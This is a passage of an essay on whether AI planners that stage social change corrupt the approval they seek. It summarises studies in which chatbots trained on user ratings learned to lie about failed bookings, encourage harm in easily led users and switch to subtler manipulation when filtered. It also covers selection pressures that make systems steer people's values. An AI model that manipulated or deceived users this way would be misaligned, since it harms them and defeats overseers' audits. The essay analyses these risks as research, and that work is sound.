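where *EU*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the expected total score as judged by someone in state *θ*. The ParetoUD objective then chooses a plan from those that pass, such that no other passing plan is better under one set of values and at least as good under all the rest.

In the privacy example, the mood device and anonymity each fail this standard on their own, because each scores −1.7 under the values that living with the other would produce. Together they pass, because the package scores 1.0 whatever weight people put on privacy. So the strictest standard allows the outcome that people wanted most at the start and couldn't get by voting on one proposal at a time.

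Most plans won't have such a package. For Bob and Diana, the only policy that passes is to do nothing, so Diana stays on the sofa. Von Weizsäcker didn't want people's starting preferences to block progress, but this standard lets those preferences, and every alternative set, block a change. Carroll and colleagues accept that the standard may be too cautious. They suggest that if a system can do nothing that is clearly good under every set of values, developers may need to ask whether to build it at all.

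The standard also becomes stricter as the planner becomes more powerful. If a planner could turn people into fanatics who hated all technology, those fanatics would get a veto over every new device, even if nobody intended to create them. Applying the standard would require knowing every set of values that the plans could produce. Carroll and colleagues assume this knowledge to show that the problem remains even with it, but nobody has it for a society that has ended paid work.

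### How selection can steer without intention

A planner can steer people without understanding any of this. Suppose an open agency generates many plans, predicts how much approval each would win, and shows officials the plans with the highest predictions. Ten changes can be made in 3,628,800 different orders. Since every order contains the same changes, predicted approval can differ for only two reasons. Some orders work better in practice, for example because they are cheaper or less disruptive, and others do more to change the voters in ways that make them approve. Selecting the orders with the highest predicted approval favours both kinds of order.

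Here is an invented example of how strong the second effect could be. Suppose an order's predicted approval is the sum of its practical merit and its effect on the voters, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. If the agency picks the order with the highest predicted approval from 100 random ones, that order's effect on the voters will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, which only about 4% of orders reach. If it picks from 3,628,800 independent draws, the average rises to 3.6 standard deviations, which only about one order in 6,000 reaches.

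If the effect on voters varied only a quarter as much as practical merit, the winner of the larger search would still have an effect about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, roughly in the top 11%. Real orders resemble one another, so a search through them would find somewhat less extreme cases than these figures suggest. But whatever the exact figures, as long as some orders win approval by changing the voters, selecting for approval makes such orders more likely to be chosen.

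A planner can change people's values this way without aiming to, and Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives broadly enough to include such cases. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence people if every policy that does best on it changes how their values develop. This holds even if the system is unaware of the change or the change is a side effect.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that selection can produce this behaviour even in systems designed to ignore the future. In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one, the other becomes less variable next time and easier to predict. A program that minimises only its current error has no reason to guess that high, and programs with ordinary training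 didn't.

The researchers then trained several programs in parallel. At regular intervals, they replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. They hadn't changed the measure of error, but this selection could lead programs to make the high guess often. The programs that scored best had happened to make their own future task easier, so the researchers copied them.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations could change users' interests. With the same kind of selection, those interests changed earlier, faster and further. Because the researchers designed the simulated interests to be changeable, the result is evidence of how selection affects interests that can change, but not of how easily real readers' interests change.

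An open agency might apply the same kind of selection without meaning to. Its managers would naturally keep the planning models whose past plans had won the most approval and replace the others. Even if they told every model to plan only for the next vote, this would favour models whose plans had earlier stages that made later votes easier to win.

### What if the planner has no goal of its own?

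In Drexler's account of open agencies, the models that write plans are "not agents that seek goals". The essay *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* likewise argues that a system could supply useful plans for a user's goals without having goals of its own in any meaningful sense. If so, the planner would have no reason to care whether people approved of its plans, or to steer their values.

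This reply works for an agency that doesn't select for approval. Suppose a model writes five possible orders and the officials choose the cheapest. The order still affects how people judge the later stages, but it is as likely to turn them against the plan as in favour of it, unless cost happens to be linked to approval.

But an open agency discards most of the plans it generates, so the rule for choosing among them matters as much as the model that wrote them. If the rule is to choose the plan with the highest predicted approval, the agency as a whole does what a single approval-seeking planner would do, even if the model that generates the plans doesn't seek approval. Officials may apply this rule themselves if they look through a hundred forecasts and choose the plan with the fewest predicted protests.

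*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes a similar point in a dialogue about dangerous plans. One speaker, John, thinks the problem lies in how hard it is to search for powerful plans safely, and that people often mistakenly locate it in the AI that makes decisions. Removing the planner's goals doesn't solve the problem if the search still favours plans that change the values of the people judging them.

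Officials could reject any plan that was obviously manipulative, but the plans they approved would still include some whose influence nobody had noticed. If developers later trained the generator on the approved plans, it would learn to write more like them, and so might soon develop a tendency to steer people's values that it didn't have at first.

### Chatbots trained to please their users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers then retrained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones, and repeated the process.

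They created four settings in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or violence, and the chatbot learned to give it.
- When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks.
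- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although nobody had asked for it. The researchers found similar results with larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and their background information suggested that they were easily led. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the rest appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect any difference from the original model. Someone auditing a planner by its average effect on people could miss the same kind of targeting.

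Williams and colleagues then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead of lying about the booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Inspecting a planner's plans for obvious manipulation could likewise lead it to manipulate people more subtly.

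When the researchers let a chatbot from the therapy setting write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers, but the result suggests that officials couldn't rely on a planner's explanation of why it chose an order.

The smoking conversations are the closest to a staged transformation. The chatbot influences what a user does, and the user enjoys it, which improves the ratings for the rest of the conversation. But the researchers programmed the simulated users to enjoy the harmful choice, and they call this set-up unrealistic. None of the settings involved real users, and the researchers designed each one to reward bad behaviour. The results show that a chatbot trained on approval can learn to manipulate users when manipulation earns approval, but they don't show how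 often real people would reward it.

The study also provides little evidence about long sequences, because most of its experiments covered only one or two steps. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, the researchers saw no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over longer periods improve. Still, a chatbot that flatters someone in its next message is very different from a planner that arranges a decade of changes to win the vote at the end.

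### What would count as not steering?

Whether a planner has influenced people depends on what we compare its effects with. Carroll and colleagues use the no-action baseline, so a policy counts as influencing people if their values are likely to develop differently under it than if the planner did nothing.

This works for Bob because the system can leave him alone, but it works less well for the order of a transformation. The no-action baseline is then a society with no transformation, and ending paid work would probably change people's values wherever it came in the sequence. All 3,628,800 orders would therefore count as influencing people, and comparing them with the baseline wouldn't distinguish an order chosen to win votes from one chosen because the machinery had to be built first. Constrained real-time reward would reject every order because it forbids any departure from the baseline.

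Carroll and colleagues face a version of this problem with clickbait, because a recommender has to show its users something, just as a planner has to put some stage first. They treat showing ordinary news as the equivalent of doing nothing, because they expect a site that ranks posts by upvotes to show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

A planner's default might be the order in which the changes would have arrived anyway. Even without a planner, companies would probably sell mood devices eventually and legislators would debate anonymity. But nobody can observe that order once the planner has acted, and it wouldn't be neutral. The company with the largest advertising budget might get its product adopted first, and people's values would adapt to that.

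Another option is to set the order by lottery. In the privacy example, a lottery would stop the planner from choosing among the possible outcomes, but people's values would change just as much. It could also produce a bad order, such as one that ends paid work before anyone has arranged another source of income.

A more useful test is whether the planner would have chosen the same order if it had affected people's approval differently. An order chosen because it was cheapest passes, because its cost would have been the same. An order kept because it had the highest predicted approval may fail, even if nobody in the agency meant to steer anyone. The test requires an honest record of how the agency chose the order, including the plans it discarded, but it doesn't require describing a society in which nothing happens.

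The test identifies only steering, which is one kind of influence. A planner could pass it and still, by taking the easiest route, lead people to approve of a society they would have refused at the start.

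## When does later endorsement count in a plan's favour?

Suppose the planner in the privacy example hides nothing. It gives people only true information, holds an open vote on every proposal, and offers the mood device first because that order is cheapest. Thirty years later, people are glad to have both the mood device and the thought-reading device. The people who cast the first vote would have rejected that society if the planner had offered it to them as a whole.

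How much later endorsement supports a plan depends on whose judgement has authority. People who have lived with the result could have it, or people who haven't yet been through any of the changes. Some philosophers look instead at how the new values came about, or at what people would endorse if they reflected far better than anyone does in practice.

### The people who have lived with it

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, describes a one-time chance to become a vampire. These vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires and say it is the best thing ever.

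Paul calls this kind of change a transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that people who go through one learn what something is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way, and that their core preferences or goals may change too. The learning is a good reason to listen to the vampires, since they have tried both lives and you have tried only one. But they now have a vampire's preferences, which may be the only reason they like being vampires.

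People already rely on later endorsement when they raise children. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, traces the idea to the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who in 1972 compared parental restrictions to a wager that the child will eventually see the sense in them. Parents teach the child the values by which it will judge them, so they can make its approval more likely. Yet most adults who are grateful that their parents sent them to school don't seem mistaken. If approval never counted when the thing approved of had helped cause it, hardly anyone's approval of their own education or culture would count.

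Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, uses consent as the basis for a general theory of when paternalism is justified. Carter defines paternalism as coercive interference with someone mainly for their own good. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes and criticises Carter's conditions, under which the person can consent beforehand or afterwards, or simply be disposed to consent if asked or if told a relevant fact.

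Carter defended later consent, but the master's thesis that preceded the article, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), makes an exception for consent gained by "warping" the subject's preferences. Without this exception, a kidnapper could justify a kidnapping by brainwashing the victim into being grateful for it. This is the most serious weakness of later consent, and a self-endorsing outcome raises the same worry.

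The exception is only useful if we can tell warping from ordinary influence. Chwang argues that the timing of consent is not what makes brainwashing wrong. If a surgeon brainwashed a patient into agreeing to an operation the next day, the consent would be worthless even though it came before the operation. Chwang suggests that when brainwashing changes someone's mind, their earlier opinion should count for more. Children in a cult never had an earlier opinion, so for them he looks at how the approval came about, and rejects approval that bypassed their rational faculties. He admits that his line between acceptable and unacceptable causes is vague.

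The open planner doesn't brainwash anyone, but it relies partly on people getting used to changes, which isn't reasoning. In Gothenburg, people came to like the congestion charge mainly because it was already there. If getting used to something counts as bypassing reason, then much of the approval in any staged transformation is invalid, and so is most people's fondness for their home town. If it doesn't, the open planner passes the test. The rule about earlier opinions also stops working after a generation, because many of the people voting in year thirty grew up with the mood device and never gave privacy a weight of 0.5.

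Chwang also distinguishes consent from gladness. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into the bag. You can be glad the bag is gone and still demand that the prankster pay for it. Consenting afterwards means giving up that complaint, which people can do even if they wish the thing hadn't happened. So a poll showing that 90% of people like the thought-reading device doesn't show that they accept how the planner led them to it. Pollsters would have to ask about that separately, after explaining why the planner chose that order of changes.

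Another objection is that the person might die before consenting. Chwang replies that the important question may be whether the person intervening had good reason to expect consent. A surgeon can also be wrong about whether a patient agreed beforehand, but that doesn't make prior consent useless. This reply works well for pulling a stranger back from an unsafe bridge. It is less reassuring when applied to a planner, because the better a planner is at shaping people's values, the more confidently it can expect their approval. Only the exception for warping would then keep the planner from counting approval it had produced itself.

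### When people would be happy either way

Economists and lawyers have argued over a milder version of this problem. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend small changes in how choices are presented, such as automatic enrolment in a pension, if these make people better off "as judged by themselves". But a nudge may also change how people judge whether they are better off.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, thinks most nudges avoid this difficulty. A heart patient who forgets his pills wants the text messages that remind him. A smoker who has failed to quit may welcome the gruesome pictures on cigarette packets. The hard case is Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She prefers it and has no interest in switching. If the employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have preferred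 that one, so she will say she is better off whichever way she is nudged.

Sunstein concludes that people's own judgement is still enough to rule out options they would dislike afterwards, but not to choose between two they would like. That choice requires investigating people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people choose when no default influences them. He admits that he isn't entirely comfortable counting a nudge as a success because it changed what people prefer, and quotes the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

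Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, argues that Sunstein can't rely on the later judgement staying the same. In one of Sunstein's examples, a doctor persuades Thomas to have an operation by stressing what he could lose without it. Sugden imagines that, just before surgery, Thomas reads a website that stresses the operation's risks and wishes he had refused. If Thomas's judgement depends on how someone describes the options, it can't determine which description to use. Sugden also doubts that Thomas has a stable underlying preference. Economists often try to reconstruct what a person would choose without errors or biases, but he sees no psychological basis for assuming that such a preference exists.

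Sugden's objection fits the short experiments best. The people whose priorities shifted briefly after talking to a chatbot were probably like Thomas, and another conversation might have shifted them back. Someone who has lived with the mood device for thirty years may be more like Mary. No website will make them want their old life back. Their judgement is stable, but it would have been just as stable in favour of anonymity.

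Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the criterion gives no definite answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with either choice. They think measures of welfare might settle some cases, despite serious doubts about whether the two lives can be compared. For the mood device and anonymity, researchers could measure loneliness, sleep or early deaths in each society. If anonymity made people die ten years younger, that would be a strong reason to offer the mood device first. But if the mood device reduced loneliness and anonymity reduced the fear of embarrassment, researchers would have to decide how much each benefit matters, which the two societies disagree about.

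The debate between Sunstein and Sugden helps separate Diana, whose AI trainer nudges her off the sofa, from Bob, the converted conspiracy theorist. Diana may have admitted beforehand that she lacks willpower, while Bob never asked for help in believing conspiracy theories. About 70% of the 200 or so people in Sunstein's informal survey said they had some problem with self-control. Sugden thinks admitting a problem is too weak a test and would rather see how many people choose to restrict themselves. When a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users added a button that locked gamblers out of their own accounts, people locked about 3,000 accounts a week. A planner that claims to be curing a weakness could take a similar test by first offering the change to people who want to be rid of that weakness.

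### The people deciding now

The plan hasn't changed the people who vote before the first stage, which gives them one clear advantage as judges. If only their values count, a planner gains nothing by producing approval later. They would refuse the cheapest order if they were told where it leads, however pleased their successors would be.

A planner who protected people's existing values from any change would never let them learn to value anything new. In 1959, about two-thirds of the men who voted in a Swiss referendum refused to let women vote in national elections, but in 1971 about two-thirds approved it. Several cantons had let women vote in cantonal elections in the meantime, so this was a sort of staged change. A planner loyal to the male voters of 1959 would have treated the later result as a corruption of their values. Hardly anyone in Switzerland would now agree, and it would be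 odd to dismiss their opinion because they grew up with women voting.

A defender of present values could answer that people today also value learning, and can approve in advance of changes that come from it. That is reasonable, but the first voters would need a lot of foresight, because they would have to say which changes in themselves would count as learning before they knew what there was to learn. Sebo and Paul (2021) argue in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that when choices change what we care about in ways we can't fully anticipate, we are less able to make informed, rational and authentic plans, collectively as well as individually.

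Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, and scores each option by a weighted average of their values. The future selves are the ones the person would have if they chose that option. In the simplest version for the privacy example, only the starting population and the final population count. If *p* is the share of the weight that the starting population gets, then

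overall score = *p* × (score at the starting weights) + (1 − *p*) × (score at the final weights).

The mood device and the thought-reading device together score −1.0 at the start and 5.4 at the end, and either the mood device or anonymity alone scores 0.5 and then 2.7. The mood device and anonymity together score 1.0 throughout. The best outcome depends on *p*:

| Weight on the starting population | Best outcome |
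|---|---|
| Below 64% | Mood device and thought-reading device |
| Between 64% and 77% | Mood device alone or anonymity alone, which tie |
| Above 77% | Mood device and anonymity together |

Splitting the weight equally therefore favours the society that the first voters would have refused. Someone has to choose the weights, and Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires one particular set. The result also depends on how many later populations count. If each year's population gets an equal say over thirty years, the starting population has about 3% of the weight, and the compromise is almost the same as letting the final population decide. The average also favours people who are easy to please, such as a final population that gives its own society a score of 5.4.

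Still, the average has an advantage over a simple vote because it includes past views. When people in year thirty decide whether to keep the devices, the first voters' reluctance also counts. A society might reasonably give that reluctance weight if those voters had made sacrifices for a future they expected to be different.

Another way to respect the people deciding now is to leave transformative choices to the person who will undergo them. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi has proposed a right to "revelatory autonomy", roughly a right to discover through your own choices who you will become. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, think this right obscures the point it is supposed to explain. Whatever we call this concern, it is hard to reconcile with a majority vote. If 51% approve the mood device and it transforms everybody's social life, the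 other 49% go through the change without having chosen it. Justifying the change to them would depend more on their later gladness than justifying it to people who voted yes.

### How the values came about

We could examine how people's values changed, instead of choosing between the earlier and later people. The philosopher John Christman developed a test of this kind in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Under this test, a desire is a person's own if they paid attention to how it developed and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention. They must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and free of influences that prevent reflection, such as hypnosis. Christman later put more emphasis on whether people would feel alienated from a value after reflecting on its history.

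The test doesn't require people to create their values from nothing. *Autonomy and Paternalism* (Phipps-Morgan, 2012) describes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's point that people need at least a rudimentary character before they can choose a new one, and that their upbringing inevitably supplies much of that first character.

Christman's test can give different results for the same values, depending on why the planner chose the order of changes. Suppose the people of year thirty learn that they care so much about closeness partly because the mood device came first. If the planner chose that order to save money, most of them would probably not mind. If it chose the order because it forecast that they would then accept the thought-reading device, many would feel used. The planner's reasons therefore matter even when every fact it supplied was true and every vote was free, so people would again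 need an honest record of how it chose the order.

The main difficulty is that the history shaped the people who are judging it. Someone who now loves the thought-reading device may be grateful for the forecast that led them to it. Christman can reply that the value must survive reflection in a range of circumstances, so it isn't enough for people to approve while surrounded by others who feel the same. But almost no value would survive if the range had to include having lived for years with anonymity instead. If the range leaves that out, people may not notice the planner's influence.

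A bad history can also produce a good value. A soldier who comes to hate war by fighting in one may wish he had never gone, but his hatred of war has at least as much authority as that of someone who stayed at home. He rejects the suffering, but he may think it taught him something true. To separate the suffering from the lesson, we have to judge whether the experience did teach him something, as well as whether he would have resisted it.

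In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, applies similar ideas to AI, arguing that AI systems must avoid both causing illegitimate value change and preventing legitimate change. On this account, whether a change is legitimate depends on the process that led to it, and most of all on how far people directed that process themselves and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it.

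In Ammann's examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley watches whatever videos a recommendation algorithm offers and gradually becomes obsessed with jazz. Daniel's change looks legitimate and Elsa's doesn't, although both end up with the same taste. Finley's is harder to classify. Nobody forced him to watch the videos, but he didn't set out to change, and the algorithm may have exploited his habits.

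People under the open planner are between Daniel and Finley. They vote for each stage and can stop, so they have more control than Finley had. But Daniel was trying to appreciate jazz, and he could redirect his efforts towards anything else that interested him. The first voters only wanted to share their moods with their friends, not to become people who would share their thoughts, and they can't redirect the plan if the planner alone chooses what to offer next. If the planner published the whole forecast and let people choose among the orders, their position would be closer to Daniel's.

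One reader objected that some good changes leave no way to turn back. A hanging bridge, for example, might be safe to cross but dangerous to stop on. Someone might approve of crossing it both now and after any amount of reflection, even though they can't change course halfway. Ammann thought this was a reasonable objection but was unwilling to give up the requirement, and accepted that keeping it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. Ending most paid work might be similar to crossing the bridge, since stopping with half the employers gone could be worse than either finishing or never starting.

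Another critic rejected the idea that people's basic values should change. On this view, people have some *terminal values*, which they care about for their own sake, and many *instrumental values*, which they hold because these serve the terminal ones. People may change their minds about how to organise society, but only because they can use their terminal values to judge whether a change is an improvement. An AI system would then need to identify those terminal values and keep them fixed.

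If the critic is right, the weight people give to privacy is partly an opinion about how to live well with others. The mood-device society and the anonymity society should agree once they have exchanged all the relevant facts, including what each life is like. If they still disagree, they differ in what they ultimately want. The critic conceded that real people are too confused and inconsistent to have completely fixed terminal values, so the two societies may have no underlying agreement to discover. A planner that claimed to have discovered one would be choosing which of people's inconsistent wishes to call fundamental.

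Ammann doesn't see keeping values fixed as a neutral option either. Suppose George asks an AI assistant what hobby to take up, and the assistant optimises for the values he already has. He will never discover an interest that those values don't point to. If this happened across a whole society, it could prevent the kind of change the Swiss voters went through, without anyone deciding to prevent it.

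### What people would want after ideal reflection

The people at the start lack experience, and the planner has influenced the people at the end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tried to avoid relying on either group in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his opening example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help him should give him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

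Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI system should try to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. The system would act only where it could predict these wishes well enough and they largely agreed. On this view, later endorsement is evidence of what people would want with more experience, but it isn't decisive, because experience can also mislead them.

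Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, challenged this approach in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). There are many ways to idealise a person, and they may produce different values. Even someone who reflects carefully could settle on different values depending on which of two arguments they met first. To say which result reveals their true values, we would need a standard for choosing among the ways of reflecting, and people would disagree about that standard too. Carlsmith still thinks it can be useful to imagine what a wiser version of yourself would say, but at some point people may have to decide what to value, because there is no existing answer for them to discover.

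For a planner, this brings back the problem that ideal reflection was supposed to solve. Suppose the planner simulates the first voters thinking everything through, and the simulated voters have to experience each life to learn what it is like. The life they try first will shape how they judge the other. Whoever runs the simulation chooses the order of the experiences, just as the planner chose the order of the stages.

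Running all the orders would at least show how much the order matters. In the privacy example, three of the six orders end with the mood device and three with anonymity, so neither result has a majority. Yudkowsky's rule would prevent the system from imposing either one. It might still allow the mood device and anonymity together, since everyone prefers that package to doing nothing. But the package wouldn't be the favourite of people who had come to care much more about one of the two.

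Whether societies that make the changes in different orders end up with the same values may depend on whether there are moral facts. Suppose there is a truth about how much privacy matters, and careful reflection tends to lead people towards it. The mood-device society and the anonymity society would then come to agree, and the order would affect only how long each was mistaken. Those mistakes could still do harm, but a planner could limit it by delaying irreversible stages until people had thought for longer. Later endorsement would count for more as the two societies' views converged.

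If two societies came to agree, that wouldn't prove they had found the truth. They might converge because all humans share certain tastes, or because the same AI advisers taught both of them. Moral facts could also exist even if human reflection never found them. Two thoughtful societies might then disagree forever, and at least one would be wrong.

If there are no moral facts, people's values might still converge on reflection for psychological reasons. If they don't, there may be several societies that people would endorse on reflection, with nothing beyond their own values to rank them. The lack of a right answer seems a poor reason to conclude that the planner can pick any of them without doing harm. Most towns would object if a painter chose the colour of the town hall without asking, even though no colour is the correct one. When nothing outside people's values can settle the question,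 it matters more that they make the choice themselves.

This concern remains even if there are moral facts. Elsa's cult could be right about jazz and still have wronged her by the way it taught her. Similarly, a planner that arranged people's experiences so that they came to give privacy the correct weight could still owe them an explanation, even if the outcome was good.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take these difficulties as a reason to stop trying to align AI systems with anyone's preferences. They note that it is unclear what such alignment means when a person's preferences change or conflict across situations. They propose that each system instead meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate and agree on those standards.

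People with very different ideas of justice can agree that a judge shouldn't take bribes, whatever the correct verdict is. They might likewise agree that a planner shouldn't choose an order of changes for its effect on their later approval, even if they disagree about how much privacy matters. The open planner would meet that standard, but it might fail a stricter one that also required it to warn people when the cheapest order would lead to an outcome they would now refuse. People would need to settle which standard applies before the first stage, because the stages will influence what they want from a planner.

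## Which ways of giving approval limit the planner's influence?

Rules about how a planner should behave are hard to enforce if people can't see why it chose a particular order. Another approach is to change who approves the plan and when, so that the planner gains less from choosing the order.

We can test each procedure on the privacy example, with its proposals for sharing moods (X), public anonymity (Y) and sharing thoughts (Z). The starting population gives privacy a weight of 0.5, people used to X give it 0.3 and people used to Y give it 0.7, so they score the same outcomes very differently:

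| Outcome | Starting population | People used to X | People used to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Z | −1.0 | 5.4 | −7.4 |
| X alone | 0.5 | 2.7 | −1.7 |
| Y alone | 0.5 | −1.7 | 2.7 |
| X and Y | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

### Approving the whole path first

Under whole-path approval, the starting population votes on the full sequence and nobody votes again. They refuse X followed by Z, so the planner can no longer lead people to an outcome they would have rejected at the start. But they like X alone and Y alone equally, so they will approve whichever one the planner offers. If the plan can include both, they will approve the pair.

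If voters approve the whole plan in advance, someone has to hold later voters to it. Suppose that after X, people want to drop Y and add Z. If they can change the plan, the society is back to stage-by-stage approval, and if they can't, they have lost the right to stop.

Requiring both kinds of approval would keep Z out, because the starting population refuses it. It would also prevent people from getting X and Y together, because those who have lived with either one refuse the other. Only X alone or Y alone could pass, and the planner would choose which.

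The starting population also has to judge Z without knowing what sharing thoughts is like. If the planner's description led them to expect 12 points of closeness from Z instead of 9, they would score X and Z at 0.5 and approve. Ignorance can also make people too cautious, as it may have done in Stockholm before the congestion charge trial.

Committing to a plan in advance doesn't stop the planner from designing it to steer people. In the button-pressing competition, the best fixed schedule steered people about three-quarters as much as the best adaptive one. Over thirty years, a fixed plan would also run into unforeseen wars, recessions and inventions. Whenever people amended the plan, they would be relying on values that its earlier stages had already changed.

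### Choosing an order or drawing one

Suppose the starting population sees all six orders, with an accurate forecast of where each one ends, and picks one. They reject the two that end with X and Z. The other four end with either X alone or Y alone, and they like those two outcomes equally, so they may as well pick one of the four at random. This takes the choice away from the planner, but the population still doesn't learn which society is better.

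Ten changes can be made in about 3.6 million different orders. Nobody could read a forecast for each one, so somebody would have to make a shortlist, as Plott and Levine's flying club did before its vote. A planner that makes the shortlist can fill it with orders that all lead to the same outcome.

A lottery is harder to rig, but it can still leave people with no average gain from the transformation. If they draw one of the six orders at random, they have a one in three chance of ending up with X and Z, a one in six chance of X alone and a one in two chance of Y alone. At the starting weights, the average score is zero.

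They could instead remove the two orders that end with X and Z before the draw. The average score then rises to 0.5, but three of the four remaining orders end with Y. Without Z, there would have been only two orders, with an even chance of X or Y. By adding a device that the starting population doesn't want, the planner has raised the chance of anonymity from 50% to 75%. Drawing between outcomes instead of orders would prevent this.

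People would also have to remove any unworkable orders before the draw, and whoever judged what was workable would gain some influence over the result.

### Rival planners

Rival planners in an open agency might expose each other's tricks, but they could also share the same objective. Suppose three planners all try to win the highest total approval across all the votes. All three will propose X first, because X followed by Z wins the most approval. People would see three seemingly independent recommendations for the mood device that all came from the same objective.

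In online comments, Drexler has responded to the objection that many AI systems used together would collude. He argues that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans, and that deliberately making AI systems diverse can almost guarantee that they fail to cooperate against people. This is a reasonable answer to that objection, but the three planners never needed to communicate. Building them differently would help only if it gave them different aims or led them to different plans.

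Drexler also thinks it is more important for people to understand a plan than the process that produced it, and that evaluators should favour plans with clear explanations that stand up to scrutiny. That may be enough when the plan is for a bridge, but a planner choosing the order of changes could truthfully explain that X comes first because it is ready first, even if it picked that order from thousands because it would win the most approval. Reviewers would need to see the discarded plans to find that out.

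Competition does help if one planner offers something different. A rival serving the starting population could warn them that X leads to Z, or offer X and Y together, which they prefer to X alone.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, suggests a similar use of diversity in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. It proposes training several different systems to report on what is happening, and treating an action as a problem if any of them reports tampering. A society could likewise delay a vote if even one credible forecaster predicted that the starting population would reject the outcome. ARC warns that this approach fails if developers train any of the systems to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of it. A planner that benefits when its rival's plan fails has a reason to raise false alarms.

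Rivals may also compete to manipulate people. The essay *decoupling deliberation from competition* suggests that people could agree not to use some kinds of manipulation, or divide into communities that each have such an agreement. A commenter replied that almost nobody is working on how to define manipulation or enforce a ban on it.

### A right to go back

People could keep the right to reverse any earlier stage by vote. In the privacy example, people who have X and Z would never use this right, because they would lose 2.7 points by undoing Z and 5.4 by undoing both. The planner could then cite the unused right as evidence that everyone is content.

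A stronger version would end each stage automatically after a set period, so that people had to vote to bring it back. Stockholm's trial worked this way, since the charge had already stopped when residents voted. Suppose people gave up both devices for a few years and gradually came to care more about privacy again. Once the weight they gave privacy passed 0.47, they would refuse to bring back both devices together, though they would still want X on its own. They would also be better informed than the starting population, because they would remember what both devices were like.

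A pause works only if the old values return. If the weight stays at 0.3, people go several years without something they love and then vote to bring it back. Some changes, such as ending most paid work, can't be paused.

### Judges who have not lived through the changes

A few towns could go without X, Y and Z and have a veto over each stage elsewhere. If their residents still gave privacy a weight of 0.5, they would refuse Z. But they would understand less and less about the society they were judging. They might also keep blocking changes that others had come to accept. Most Swiss male voters rejected women's suffrage in 1959, and a panel of them kept apart since then might have gone on vetoing it.

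It would also be hard to keep such a panel unchanged. Its members would read the news and hear from relatives who used the devices, and after a generation their children would start to replace them. The people most willing to live without new technology probably cared more about privacy in the first place.

A panel might be more useful as a comparison than as a veto. Its members could talk at length with people who have lived with X and Z, and then judge the devices again. If they change their minds, the approval elsewhere probably depends partly on things people can learn. If they don't, the comparison won't show whether people's values have changed or whether living with the devices has taught them something they can't explain to others.

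### Two towns, opposite orders

To find out whether order matters, researchers could run a crossover trial. In medicine, each patient in such a trial receives two treatments, half of them in one order and half in the other. Doctors often leave a gap between the treatments so that the effects of the first can wear off. Researchers wouldn't leave a gap here, because they want to measure the lasting effect of the first change.

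Suppose 20 towns volunteer to adopt both X and Y. Researchers randomly choose ten to get X first and Y five years later, and the other ten get them in the reverse order. Five years after the second change, residents of all the towns answer the same questions. By then, every town has both X and Y, and the two groups differ only in which came first.

Researchers would learn the most by asking the towns to score Z, which none of them has tried. If the latest change influences people most, towns that got X last would score Z at 2.7, and towns that got Y last would score it at −5.7. That difference would show that the order of two changes affected people's judgement of a third, which the congestion charge studies couldn't test. Researchers could return later to see whether the gap had closed, and could let the two groups compare experiences and check whether they then agreed.

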